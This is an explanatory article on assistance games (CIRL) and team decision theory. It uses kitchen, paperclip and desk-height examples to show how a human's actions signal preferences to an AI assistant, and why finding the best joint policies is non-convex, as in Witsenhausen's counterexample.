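# Why implicit signaling between a knowing human and a learning AI makes assistance hard

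## The assistance problem as a team decision

In an assistance problem, a person knows what they want, and a helper has to work it out by watching what the person does. AI researchers use this problem to model how a machine could learn someone's preferences while working for them. Economists and control engineers had already studied the same structure for decades in team decision theory, where several decision makers want the same outcome but know different things.

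A person is cooking dinner with a kitchen robot and wants either soup or salad. The robot does not know which, but both know from past evenings that the person wants soup 60% of the time. Either dish needs a chopped onion and a chopped tomato. The person chops one of the two first, the robot watches, and then the robot either heats stock or mixes a dressing. The problem goes away if the person can easily tell the robot everything they want, but people leave much of it unsaid, and then the robot has to infer the dish from which vegetable the person chops first. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the dish a cook has in mind as an example of a goal that the assistant cannot observe. Another of its examples is the folder a computer user wants to reach while clicking through a directory tree, where software that guesses the destination can offer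 a shortcut.

### Policies and two kinds of optimum

Radner (2018) defines a team as decision makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. The cook and the robot fit this definition. We call them the human and the assistant, and we call the unknown that determines what the human wants the preference parameter, θ. Here θ is either soup or salad.

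A policy is a rule that maps what a member knows to what it does. The human's policy assigns a first vegetable to each value of θ. The assistant's policy assigns a preparation to each vegetable it might see, even one the human never picks up first. To compare policies, suppose starting with the onion is worth 1 whatever the dish, because the onion needs time to soften, and starting with the tomato is worth 0. The assistant's preparation is worth 4 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each member has four possible policies, so there are sixteen pairs. These are the expected rewards of nine of them; none of the other seven exceeds 2.6.

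| | Assistant always heats stock | Assistant takes onion to mean soup, tomato to mean salad | Assistant takes tomato to mean soup, onion to mean salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human always starts with the onion | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Human starts with onion for soup, tomato for salad | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Human starts with tomato for soup, onion for salad | 2.8 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

In the middle cell, soup evenings are worth 1 + 4 = 5 and salad evenings are worth 0 + 4 = 4, so the expected shared reward is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. No other pair of policies has a higher expected shared reward, so this pair is called team-optimal.

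Now look at the top left cell. An assistant that always heats stock gives the human no reason to start with the tomato, since that only loses the 1 for the onion. A human who always starts with the onion tells the assistant nothing, so the assistant can do no better than bet on soup. Neither can improve on 3.4 alone. Such a pair is person-by-person optimal: neither member can raise the reward by changing only their own policy. In symbols, with J for expected reward and π_H and π_A for the two policies, a pair (π_H*, π_A*) is person-by-person optimal if

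J(π_H*, π_A*) ≥ J(π_H, π_A*) for every π_H, and J(π_H*, π_A*) ≥ J(π_H*, π_A) for every π_A.

Team optimality is a stronger condition, which requires J(π_H*, π_A*) ≥ J(π_H, π_A) for every pair. The bottom right cell is also person-by-person optimal, and strictly so, because any change by one member alone makes the outcome worse. In that cell, the human and the assistant have a working code, a mapping from preferences to human actions that the assistant assumes when it interprets those actions. But the code would be better reversed, because it assigns the costly tomato to the more common dish.

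Malikopoulos (2021), in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, notes that a team-optimal pair is always person-by-person optimal, but a person-by-person optimal pair is not always team-optimal. Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni (2026), in *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures*, identify person-by-person optimality with the Nash equilibrium of game theory and describe it as what one can expect from players who had no chance to talk beforehand. The loss can be larger than in the kitchen example. Mahajan and Mannan (2014), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, warn that a person-by-person optimal pair can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best one. Suppose the cook has a hundred equally likely dishes and a hundred possible first moves. It is still person-by-person optimal for the cook to start the same way every evening and the assistant to always prepare for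 the same dish, even though the assistant is then right only one evening in a hundred.

### Who knows what, and when

If both members knew θ, they would earn 5 every evening. The team-optimal pair earns 0.4 less, or 4.6 on average, because the human starts with the tomato on salad evenings so that the assistant can tell the dishes apart. Choosing an action partly for what a teammate will learn from observing its effects is called signaling.

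Whether team members have any reason to signal depends on the information structure, which specifies who knows what and when. In a static structure, no member's action affects what another member observes. *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control* (Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, 2012) describes a static team with three possible states of the world. One member can tell only whether the state is the first, the other only whether it is the third, and each chooses between two actions. With the losses in the example, the best pair of policies has an expected loss of 0.3. Two fully informed members could do no better, so the split in knowledge does not increase the expected loss here. In other static teams it often does, but members cannot reduce that loss by using their actions to inform each other, because their observations depend only on nature.

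The kitchen has a dynamic structure because the assistant sees the human's chopping. A dynamic structure can still be easy if everyone who acts also knows whatever the earlier actors knew. Control theorists call such a structure classical, and the team can plan as a single decision maker would. The kitchen's structure is nonclassical because the assistant sees the human chop the onion but lacks the knowledge that led the human to do it.

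### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put problems of this kind into a standard mathematical form. They called it CIRL, after their title, and the name "assistance game" has since come into use for the same thing. An assistance game consists of:

- a set of world states s;
- two sets of actions, one for the human (a_H) and one for the assistant (a_A);
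- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A), which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters, with the true θ visible only to the human;
- one reward function R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which scores both members;
- a common prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probability distribution over first states and preferences, which both members know;
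- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Nature draws the first state and θ from the prior, and θ then stays fixed. At each step both members see the state, act, collect the same reward and see what the other did. A policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions, and the human's may depend on θ as well. The two want to maximize

J(π_H, π_A) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_A,t; θ) ],

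the expected sum of discounted rewards. The order of moves varies from paper to paper. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, let the human move first at every step, so that the assistant can respond at once. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, strip each round down to the kitchen's three stages: the human learns θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward. Their pairs play many such rounds, and θ may change between them.

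The assistant shares the human's reward without acquiring the human's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning, but should not start wanting coffee itself. Its objective from the start is to fulfill its owner's wishes, and it learns what those wishes are.

The team-optimal pair of policies in this game is the one the human and the assistant would choose if they could coordinate perfectly before the human observed θ. In the kitchen, they would agree the night before, without knowing the next day's dish, that a tomato means salad. The timing matters because the policies have to work on average over all the preferences the human might have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish computing this pair from playing the game well in practice. Nobody can program the human's policy, and policies chosen separately may follow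 different codes, which can lead to results like the 0.4 and 0.6 in the table. The team-optimal reward is therefore an upper limit for any real assistant with the same information.

An assistance game gives the human and the assistant the same reward by definition, so none of this difficulty comes from conflicting interests. Principal–agent theory in economics, by contrast, studies how an employer can design pay so that an employee with their own desires will serve the employer's ends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the difference in information, because a designer who knew the correct reward function could simply program it in. This is true within the model because the shared reward is assumed, but whether training produces a system with that objective is a separate question. Even if it does, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find two remaining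 sources of difficulty: the human and the assistant begin without a common language, and each human action has to both earn reward and convey information.

### Terms from probability and computation

The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over θ, given what it has observed. The assistant starts with the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule after each human action. Suppose it assumes that the human starts with the onion on 90% of soup evenings and 50% of salad evenings. If it sees an onion, it should put the probability of soup at (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 73%. If it instead assumes the code in the table's middle row, the same onion makes soup certain. If it assumes that the human always starts with the onion, the probability stays at 60%. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress, the change in belief depends on the human's entire policy, including what the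 human would have done with other preferences. Because the prior is common, the human can also work out what the assistant will believe.

A reward-maximization problem is convex if a blend of two candidate solutions always yields at least the same blend of their rewards. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best there is. The kitchen problem is not convex. Suppose each member tosses a private coin to choose between the two working codes, which are worth 4.6 and 4.4. If the problem were convex, the expected reward would be at least their average, 4.5. But the members choose different codes half the time, which lowers the expected reward to 2.5.

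The remaining terms describe how much time or memory it takes to solve a problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. A problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete if it is hard for that class and also belongs to it.

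The kitchen example can illustrate three levels of planning problem. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a single decision maker sees the current state and acts, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. An assistant that knew the dish and the human's habits would face an MDP. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, so the decision maker must act on a belief about it. The assistant faces a POMDP if the human's habits are fixed and it knows them but not the dish. In a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several members share a reward but each acts on its own observations, and the task is to find all their policies together. Finding the best pair of policies for the human and assistant is a special Dec-POMDP, because θ is the only thing that one member knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues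 use that fact to turn the game into a single-agent POMDP.

### Origins

Team theory began in economics. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) wanted a scientific account of organizations that drew on the theories of games, statistical decisions and communication. He proposed to begin with "a particularly simple form of organization which we call a team." Radner and Marschak presented the mathematics the same year in a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems*, which appeared in a journal in 1962. Their 1972 book defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006).

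The early theory covered static teams. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen studied dynamic teams, first in a two-stage counterexample in 1968 and then in a general model of decentralized control in 1971. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) still described deriving optimality conditions for that general model as an open problem, and attributed the difficulty to the pattern of information.

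Fern and colleagues published an early model of AI assistance in 2007 and the full treatment in 2014. In their hidden-goal MDP, the assistant sees the state of the world and everything the human does, but not the goal. The human follows a fixed policy, which need not be a good one, and the assistant plans as if the human were part of the environment. The assistant can learn from the human, but the human never adapts in order to teach. In 2016, CIRL made the human's policy part of the problem to solve, which turned assistance into a team decision in Marschak and Radner's sense. To simplify the search for the best pair of policies, CIRL used a method that control theorists had published in 2013 for teams whose members share part of their history.

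## One action that does a job and sends a message

When the human in the kitchen chops the tomato first to signal that they want salad that evening, they are also doing work the salad needs anyway. But they chop it first only because the assistant is watching.

A little notation makes this exact. Let r(a; θ) be the reward that the human's action a brings apart from anything the assistant learns from it. Let b_a be the assistant's belief after seeing a, and V(b_a; θ) the reward the assistant goes on to earn by acting on that belief. A human who takes the assistant into account chooses a to maximize

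r(a; θ) + V(b_a; θ).

The human is signaling if the second term affects the choice. To test for this, suppose the assistant looks away, so its belief stays the same whatever the human does. On salad evenings, the human would then start with the onion instead of a tomato. On soup evenings, the human would start with the onion whether or not the assistant was watching. That onion still informs a watching assistant, because the human would have started with a tomato on a salad evening. So signaling is a feature of the human's whole policy, and a single action may not show it.

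Control theorists use the word in much the same way. *On Optimal Causal Coding of Partially Observed Markov Sources* (2010) applies it to teams with a nonclassical information structure, whose members may choose to communicate through their control actions. In *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, Grover and Sahai (2010) explain that such an action both controls the system, which lowers costs now, and communicates through the system, presumably to lower costs later. They also point out that in some control problems the actor can change the message before sending it, for example by moving the system to a state that is easier to describe. The human in an assistance game cannot do that, because nature fixes θ.

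### Talking, watching and probing

The cook could also just say "salad", which takes no effort but gets no chopping done. Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, use the term "explicit channel" for a system that exists only to carry messages. In an implicit channel, the inputs and outputs mainly serve another purpose and carry information as a byproduct, as when a car's movements show the surrounding traffic that it is about to change lanes.

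Chen and Gunduz study a controller that has to regulate a noisy system while passing an arbitrary message to an observer who sees only the system's state. If both see the state exactly, the best the controller can do is compute the usual optimal input and add a signal that encodes the message. The added signal disturbs the system and so worsens control performance. For a one-dimensional system, the highest message rate is ½ log₂(1 + cD) bits per step, where D is the loss of control performance the designer will tolerate and c is a constant that depends on the system. Each further bit therefore requires a larger loss than the one before. In an assistance game, the message is θ, which also determines which actions are good, so the human generally cannot work out an action for the job and a signal for the message separately and then add them together.

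The control theorist John Doyle objected that Witsenhausen's two-stage counterexample might be artificially hard. In the counterexample, two controllers can communicate only by signaling through the system they control, but an engineer could simply connect them by a separate channel. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) answers that no real channel has infinite capacity or perfect reliability.

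Grover and Sahai work out how the first controller should use a separate channel with limited capacity. Suppose the state of the system is a five-digit binary number, noise hides the last three digits from the second controller, and the channel can carry two digits. The first controller should send the third and fourth digits and use its control action to set the fifth to zero. It needn't send the first two, because the second controller can already read them from the system. When the separate channel is also noisy, a strategy built on this idea can outperform by an arbitrarily large factor one that sends the same information by both routes. By the same reasoning, if a cook's first vegetable already shows that dinner will be soup, the cook should use any words to say which soup.

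An assistant can also learn from a human who is not signaling. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm observes someone's behavior and infers which reward function that behavior maximizes, assuming the person acts optimally or nearly so. The human's actions depend on θ and therefore carry information about it, but the human chooses them as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a robot to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn might show it where the spare coffee is and what to do when the pot has been left on the hot plate too long. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, add that people change their behavior in response to the system they are dealing with. Engineers therefore have to consider how people will interpret the system,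 as well as how the system should interpret people.

In probing, the person or machine that acts is also the one that learns. A driver on a wet road may tap the brakes partly to find out how much grip the tires have. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied this kind of problem in the early 1960s under the name dual control. In *Informational Problems in Large Scale Systems* (1978), the control theorist Y. C. Ho described it as a trade-off between a decision's direct effect on the payoff and its indirect effect through better information for later decisions. Ho noted that with more than one decision maker, an action can also influence what the others know, which is signaling. In an assistance game, the assistant has a reason to probe for θ, but the human doesn't, because the human already knows it.

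*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies an assistant that probes the human's preferences. The human walks through a maze to a target that the assistant does not know, and the assistant decides which doors to unlock. It announces its policy before each episode, and the human then chooses a route that suits the resulting maze, without trying to teach the assistant. By varying the maze, the assistant sees how the same preference leads to different routes. In the experiments, it estimated the reward much better than standard IRL did.

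Ho also studied signaling in economics. Ho, Kastner and Wong (1978), in *Teams, signaling, and information theory*, set out to unify team decision theory, Claude Shannon's theory of communication and the economics of market signaling. Ho and Kastner (1978), in *Market signaling*, modeled the job market as a two-person decision problem and examined how noise and the cost of signaling affect its equilibria. In the usual job-market story, workers get schooling partly to show employers their ability, and the signal is believable because less able workers would find it too expensive to copy. In a team, the human shares the assistant's reward and has no reason to mislead it, so signals don't need to be costly to be believed, and any cost is a loss.

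### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example in which one can calculate when this loss is worth accepting. A human and an assistant make office supplies. The preference parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth

θp + (1 − θ)q.

The human cares only about paperclips at θ = 1 and only about staples at θ = 0. The assistant starts with a uniform prior, so it considers every value of θ equally likely.

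The human moves first and makes two items, choosing (0,2), (1,1) or (2,0), where the first number is paperclips and the second is staples. The assistant sees the choice and then makes a much larger batch, either (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0). It can make 100 items if it splits them evenly, but only 90 if they are all of one kind. Then the game ends.

The assistant's decision is simpler than the human's. Because the reward is linear in θ, only the mean of the assistant's belief about θ matters. Suppose it thinks the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. When it sees two staples, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, so it should act as though θ were the mean, 1/6.

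Now suppose the human acts as if alone. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each item is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. So the human makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. The human might make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options tie. If an assistant that expects this behavior sees two staples, its mean estimate of θ is 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 in expectation, rather than 50 of each item, which are worth 50. By symmetry, it responds to two paperclips with 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

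A human who knows how the assistant will respond is really choosing between the totals in the last column.

| Human makes | Worth | Assistant then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 2(1 − θ) | (0,90) | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1,1) | 1 | (50,50) | 50 | 51 |
| (2,0) | 2θ | (90,0) | 90θ | 92θ |

The human is indifferent between making two staples and making one of each item when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The human is indifferent between making one of each and making two of the other item when 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two values, the human should make one of each.

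When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so the human loses 0.02 by making one of each. But the assistant then responds by making 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, a gain of 4.1.

Signaling is not always worthwhile, even when it would improve the assistant's choice. An assistant that knew θ would make the mixed batch for any value between 4/9 and 5/9, a slightly wider range than the one in which the human signals for it. At θ = 0.445, the mixed batch is better than 90 staples by only 0.05, but the human would have to give up 0.11 to get it.

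Averaged over all values of θ, signaling adds little. The human and the assistant together earn 69 on average if the human acts as if alone, and 69.27 if the human signals. Even if the assistant knew θ from the start, they would average only 69.28. Most preferences in this example are strong enough that the assistant learns what it needs to know when the human acts on them.

### Why expert demonstrations fail

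A literal human acts as if alone, while a pedagogic human also chooses actions to teach the assistant. A literal assistant interprets actions as those of a literal human, while a pragmatic assistant interprets them as deliberately informative. Much of the work on robots that learn from demonstrations assumes a literal human who is good at the task, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "demonstration by expert".

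They use the paperclip example to prove that it can undermine itself. Let π^E be the expert's policy, and let br(π) be the best response to a policy π, meaning the policy that earns the most when the other member follows π. Then there are assistance games in which

br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

The inner br(π^E) is an assistant that assumes the human will act like an expert and responds as well as possible to that. The outer br is the human's best response to this assistant, which in some games is to act differently from an expert. But if the expert took a different action for each preference, the assistant would learn θ exactly, and the human could teach it nothing more.

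The designer of an assistant therefore faces a circular problem. The assistant can interpret the human only if it knows the human's policy. Expert behavior is a natural guess, but a human who understands the resulting assistant has a reason to stop behaving that way. If the designer then rebuilds the assistant around the human's new policy, the human may have a reason to change again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if they earn somewhat less reward.

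In the paperclips and staples example, the human and the assistant stop adjusting to each other after one round. A literal assistant that sees one of each is certain that θ is 0.5, whereas a pragmatic one concludes only that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean is 0.5 either way, so both assistants make the mixed batch and the human has no reason to change again. After two staples, the means differ, at 0.25 for the literal assistant and about 0.22 for the pragmatic one, but making 90 staples is still the best response for both. An assistant with more batches to choose from might act on that difference, and the human would then have to reconsider their choice.

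The human and the assistant can also settle on a pair of policies that is person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal, as with the cook who always starts with the onion. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example in which a human demonstrates routes in a world where lava makes no difference. The assistant will later have to choose between a world with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to love or hate lava, and has at least two equally good routes to demonstrate. If the human picks among them at random and the assistant ignores the choice, neither can do better by changing policy alone, and the assistant has to guess about lava later. If they instead agreed that one route means "avoid lava" and another means "seek it", the assistant would always choose correctly, and the demonstration would be just as good.

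### The navigation experiment of 2016

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used a simulated human to measure how much teaching could help in a larger problem. The human steered a robot around a grid while the assistant watched, and then the assistant took over from a random square. The reward on each square depended on its distance from a few known points, and θ specified how much the human liked or disliked being near each one.

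The expert demonstration went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the assistant learned where that square was and little else. Finding the best possible teaching route would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used an approximation. Let φ(τ) be a list of how much time a route τ spends near each point, and φ_θ the list that the assistant would expect on average from a human with preference θ. The instructive human chose the route that maximized

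φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where the first term is the reward along the route, the second is a penalty for looking unlike a human with that θ, and η sets the balance between them. In the example they show, this human visited both areas of high reward, and the assistant's estimate of the reward function was much closer to the truth.

The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn values of θ, first with 3 reward features (one for each known point) and then with 10. The assistant always used a standard IRL algorithm. Instructive demonstrations led to lower error on all three measures, with F statistics above 962. An F statistic compares the variation due to the kind of demonstration with the remaining variation, and values this high mean the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

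In Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, the main measure was regret, the reward the assistant lost by acting on an estimate of θ instead of the true value. Instructive demonstrations cut regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. The estimated rewards themselves improved much less with 10 features, where their distance from the true ones fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, but the assistant had still learned enough to act much better. These results show what a teacher can achieve when they know exactly how the learner draws its inferences, and most people know less than that about the systems they use.

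In a follow-up, the researchers varied how close to optimal the assistant expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when it expected moderate noise. An assistant that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, the human can't show it the exact value of θ, because many values have the same optimal route. The paperclip assistant has the same problem when it expects an expert, since an expert would make two staples whether θ is 0.1 or 0.49.

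## Why the search for the best pair of policies is not convex

Assistance problems are rarely convex, so a designer who improves a pair of policies in small steps can get stuck far from the best pair. In the kitchen example, when the human and the AI each tossed a coin to choose between two good codes, they did much worse than with either code alone. A smaller example shows that something similar happens whenever signals are useful and sending them carries no penalty.

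### Two codes and their average

Suppose θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human presses one of two buttons, labeled 0 and 1. The assistant sees which button the human pressed and guesses θ. Both get a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, whichever button the human pressed. In the identity code, the human presses the button that matches θ and the assistant guesses the number on it. In the swapped code, the human presses the other button and the assistant guesses the number that wasn't pressed. With either code, the guess is always right and the reward is 1.

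Averaging the policies makes each member follow each code half the time, with the two choosing independently. The human then presses both buttons equally often whatever θ is, so the assistant learns nothing and the pair scores 1/2.

If the human follows the identity code with probability p and the assistant follows it with probability q, the score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For a fixed q, the score is a straight line in p, so optimizing either member's policy alone is easy. As a function of both p and q, the score has a saddle. If p and q rise together from 0 to 1, the score falls from 1 to 1/2 and then climbs back to 1. At the midpoint, the human presses at random, so the assistant learns nothing from the button, and the assistant guesses at random, so the human has no reason to prefer a button. The midpoint is therefore person-by-person optimal, even though it earns half the reward of either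 code.

The argument works for any number of free buttons. If we shuffle the button labels in the human's policy and undo the shuffle in the assistant's, the reward stays the same, so every shuffle of a team-optimal pair is also team-optimal. If the problem were convex, the average of all these pairs would be team-optimal too. But in the average, the human presses every button equally often whatever θ is, so the assistant learns nothing from the presses. The average pair therefore does no better than a pair that doesn't signal, and the problem is not convex whenever a free signal can increase the reward.

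The members could mix codes without a mismatch by tossing one coin that both can see and both using the code it picks. But the mixture's expected reward is only the average of the rewards of its codes, so someone still has to find a good code first.

In most assistance games, the human's actions directly affect the reward, so relabeling changes the reward a little, as it did with the two kitchen codes. This small difference does not remove the dip in reward between the codes, but it makes one code worse than the other, so a search that stops there has not found the best pair of policies.

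### One policy inside another

The buttons are a special case of a more general pattern. Let f be the human's policy and g the assistant's. If the assistant sees the human's action exactly, its own action is g(f(θ)), so a change in f changes the input to g.

Even very simple costs stop being convex under this composition. Let θ be a number with mean 0 and variance 1. The human chooses a = λθ, the assistant chooses b = μa, and the cost is (b − θ)². This cost is quadratic, and so convex, in the assistant's action. But in terms of the two policies, its average is

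(λμ − 1)².

The cost is 0 when λ and μ are both 1, and also when both are −1. These two pairs are the identity and swapped codes from before, now applied to a continuous preference. At their midpoint, where λ and μ are both 0, the cost is 1.

In a static team, the human's actions don't affect what the assistant observes. Averaging two of the assistant's policies therefore averages its actions for each observation, so a cost that is convex in the actions is also convex in the policies. Convexity is lost when the human's policy shapes what the assistant observes and the assistant doesn't know what the human knew, because the assistant's action then depends on the composition of the two policies. Partially nested structures avoid this problem because the assistant does know what the human knew.

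### Witsenhausen's problem as assistance

Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample became the standard test case because it looks easy apart from its information structure. The state changes linearly, the objective is quadratic and the random quantities are Gaussian. With a classical information structure, those three conditions would make linear policies optimal.

Nature draws a state x₀ from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The human sees x₀ exactly and adds a correction u₁, which costs k²u₁². The state is now x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The assistant sees x₁ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 and chooses u₂ to cancel x₁, which costs it nothing. The two want to minimize

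E[ k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)² ].

*Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (Ajorlou and Jadbabaie, 2016) treats the human as a leader who wants to stay near a privately known state while coordinating with a follower. Suppose a person sets the height of a desk, and an assistant across the room has to judge that height by eye and set a second desk to match. The person's favorite height, measured from the average, is x₀, which corresponds to θ. The height they actually set is x₁. The person is worse off if x₁ differs from x₀, and both are worse off if the desks don't match.

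Researchers usually compare solutions at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. At these values, favorite heights vary five times as much as the assistant's visual errors, and a mismatch between the desks is penalized 25 times as heavily as an equally large departure from the favorite height.

Consider linear policies first. If the human sets x₁ = λx₀, the corrections cost k²σ²(1 − λ)², which at these values is just (1 − λ)². The variance of x₁ is 25λ², and the best estimate from the noisy observation has a mean squared error of 25λ²/(1 + 25λ²). The total is

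(1 − λ)² + 25λ²/(1 + 25λ²).

If the human does nothing, λ is 1 and the cost is 0.9615. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) derives the exact minimum for linear policies, 1 − k² = 0.96, which is only 0.16% lower.

Two very different linear policies reach this minimum. With λ ≈ 0.958, the human sets nearly their favorite height and leaves the assistant to estimate it. With λ ≈ 0.042, the human sets nearly the same height every time, leaving little to estimate. The assistant's best policy is to multiply what it sees by μ, and at these parameter values μ happens to equal λ in both cases. Averaging the two pairs gives λ = μ = 0.5, which yields 2.06, more than twice the minimum.

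Both pairs are also person-by-person optimal, even when the members may use nonlinear policies. If the assistant's policy is linear, the human minimizes a quadratic cost for each x₀, so the human's best policy is linear. If the human's policy is linear, x₁ is Gaussian, so the assistant's best estimate is linear. A designer who starts from either pair and improves one policy at a time therefore can't get below 0.96. A third linear pair, with λ ≈ 0.303, is also person-by-person optimal, but its cost is 1.18, which is worse than if the human did nothing.

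In Witsenhausen's nonlinear alternative, the human moves the state to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The average squared correction is 50 − 50√(2/π), or about 10.1, which contributes 0.404 to the cost after multiplying by k² = 0.04. The assistant can mistake one point for the other only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations, so its errors add almost nothing, and the total is still about 0.404, less than half the best linear cost. Zhu and Başar calculate that the best placement of the two points, near ±4, lowers the cost to about 0.365.

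### Why rounding the state helps

With a linear policy, x₁ can take any value, so the assistant can never fully remove the noise from its estimate. With rounding, the human uses only a few well-separated heights. The assistant picks the one nearest its observation and is exactly right unless the noise pushes that observation past the midpoint between two heights. Rounding requires the human to make corrections, but at k = 0.2 the penalty for them is small.

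More than two points are better still. Suppose the human rounds x₀ to the nearest point on a regular grid with spacing d. The average squared correction is then about d²/12. The assistant picks the wrong neighbor when the noise exceeds d/2, and each such mistake costs d². The total is approximately

k²d²/12 + d² · P(|noise| > d/2).

At a spacing of 7, rounding adds 0.163 to the loss and mistakes add 0.023, for a total of 0.186. At 5, rounding adds less, but mistakes are frequent, and the total is 0.39. At 9, mistakes almost disappear, but rounding alone adds 0.27.

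The human shouldn't round all the way. If the assistant is going to assume the nearest grid point c in any case, the human should minimize k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₁ − c)². The solution is

x₁ = c + (k²/(1 + k²)) (x₀ − c),

which at k = 0.2 leaves x₁ about 4% of the way from the grid point back to the original state. The mismatch this creates costs less than the human saves. Plotted against x₀, the policy looks like a staircase with slightly sloping steps, and numerical searches have found this shape again and again.

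Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, explain the slope as a compromise between two kinds of staircase. The assistant can read x₁ most easily when x₁ is a flat staircase, but the human then has to make large corrections. The human can instead make the correction u₁ a staircase, for example by moving every positive state down by a fixed amount and every negative state up by the same amount. Then x₁ rises with slope one within each step, and the corrections are much smaller. The steps should be steeper when corrections are penalized more heavily.

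Ajorlou and Jadbabaie prove that some sloped staircases are local minima, so no small change to both policies together lowers the cost. Their proof covers σ of at least 300, with kσ between roughly 0.7 and 1, and staircases of 51 steps or more. They construct a set of staircases whose steps are far enough apart that the assistant can nearly always tell which step it is seeing. When the assistant responds optimally to a staircase in this set, the human's best response is also in the set. Some of these local minima have a cost within a constant multiple of the optimum. But staircases with different numbers of steps can each be a local minimum, so a search by small improvements can end on one that is not the best.

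### How close anyone has come

These are the costs at k = 0.2 and σ = 5, with the assistant responding well to each policy.

| What the human does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leaves x₀ alone | 0.9615 |
| Best linear policy | 0.96 |
| Moves the state to +5 or −5 | 0.404 |
| Moves the state to one of two points, placed as well as possible | 0.365 |
| Rounds to a grid with spacing 7 | 0.186 |
| Best staircases from numerical searches | about 0.167 |

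In 2001, Lee, Lau and Ho found a staircase with seven main levels, at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9, and a cost of about 0.167. Later searches have lowered the cost only in the fourth decimal place.

The numerical results from 2025 and 2026 are slightly worse. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* uses the two conditions for person-by-person optimality. The assistant's action must equal the expected value of x₁ given its observation, and the human's x₁ must minimize the expected cost given the assistant's policy. These conditions form a pair of nonlinear integral equations, which the paper solves approximately to get seven levels close to the earlier ones and a cost of 0.1712. It also presents a proof that the equations have only one solution, but this cannot be right at k = 0.2 and σ = 5, because all three linear pairs above satisfy them.

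A numerical search alone cannot show how much better an undiscovered pair of policies might be. That requires a lower bound, a cost that no pair can beat. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) derived such a bound in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* and compared it with the cost of rounding to a regular grid. For every k and σ, the grid's cost is within a constant factor of the bound, and their numerical calculations put that factor below 8.

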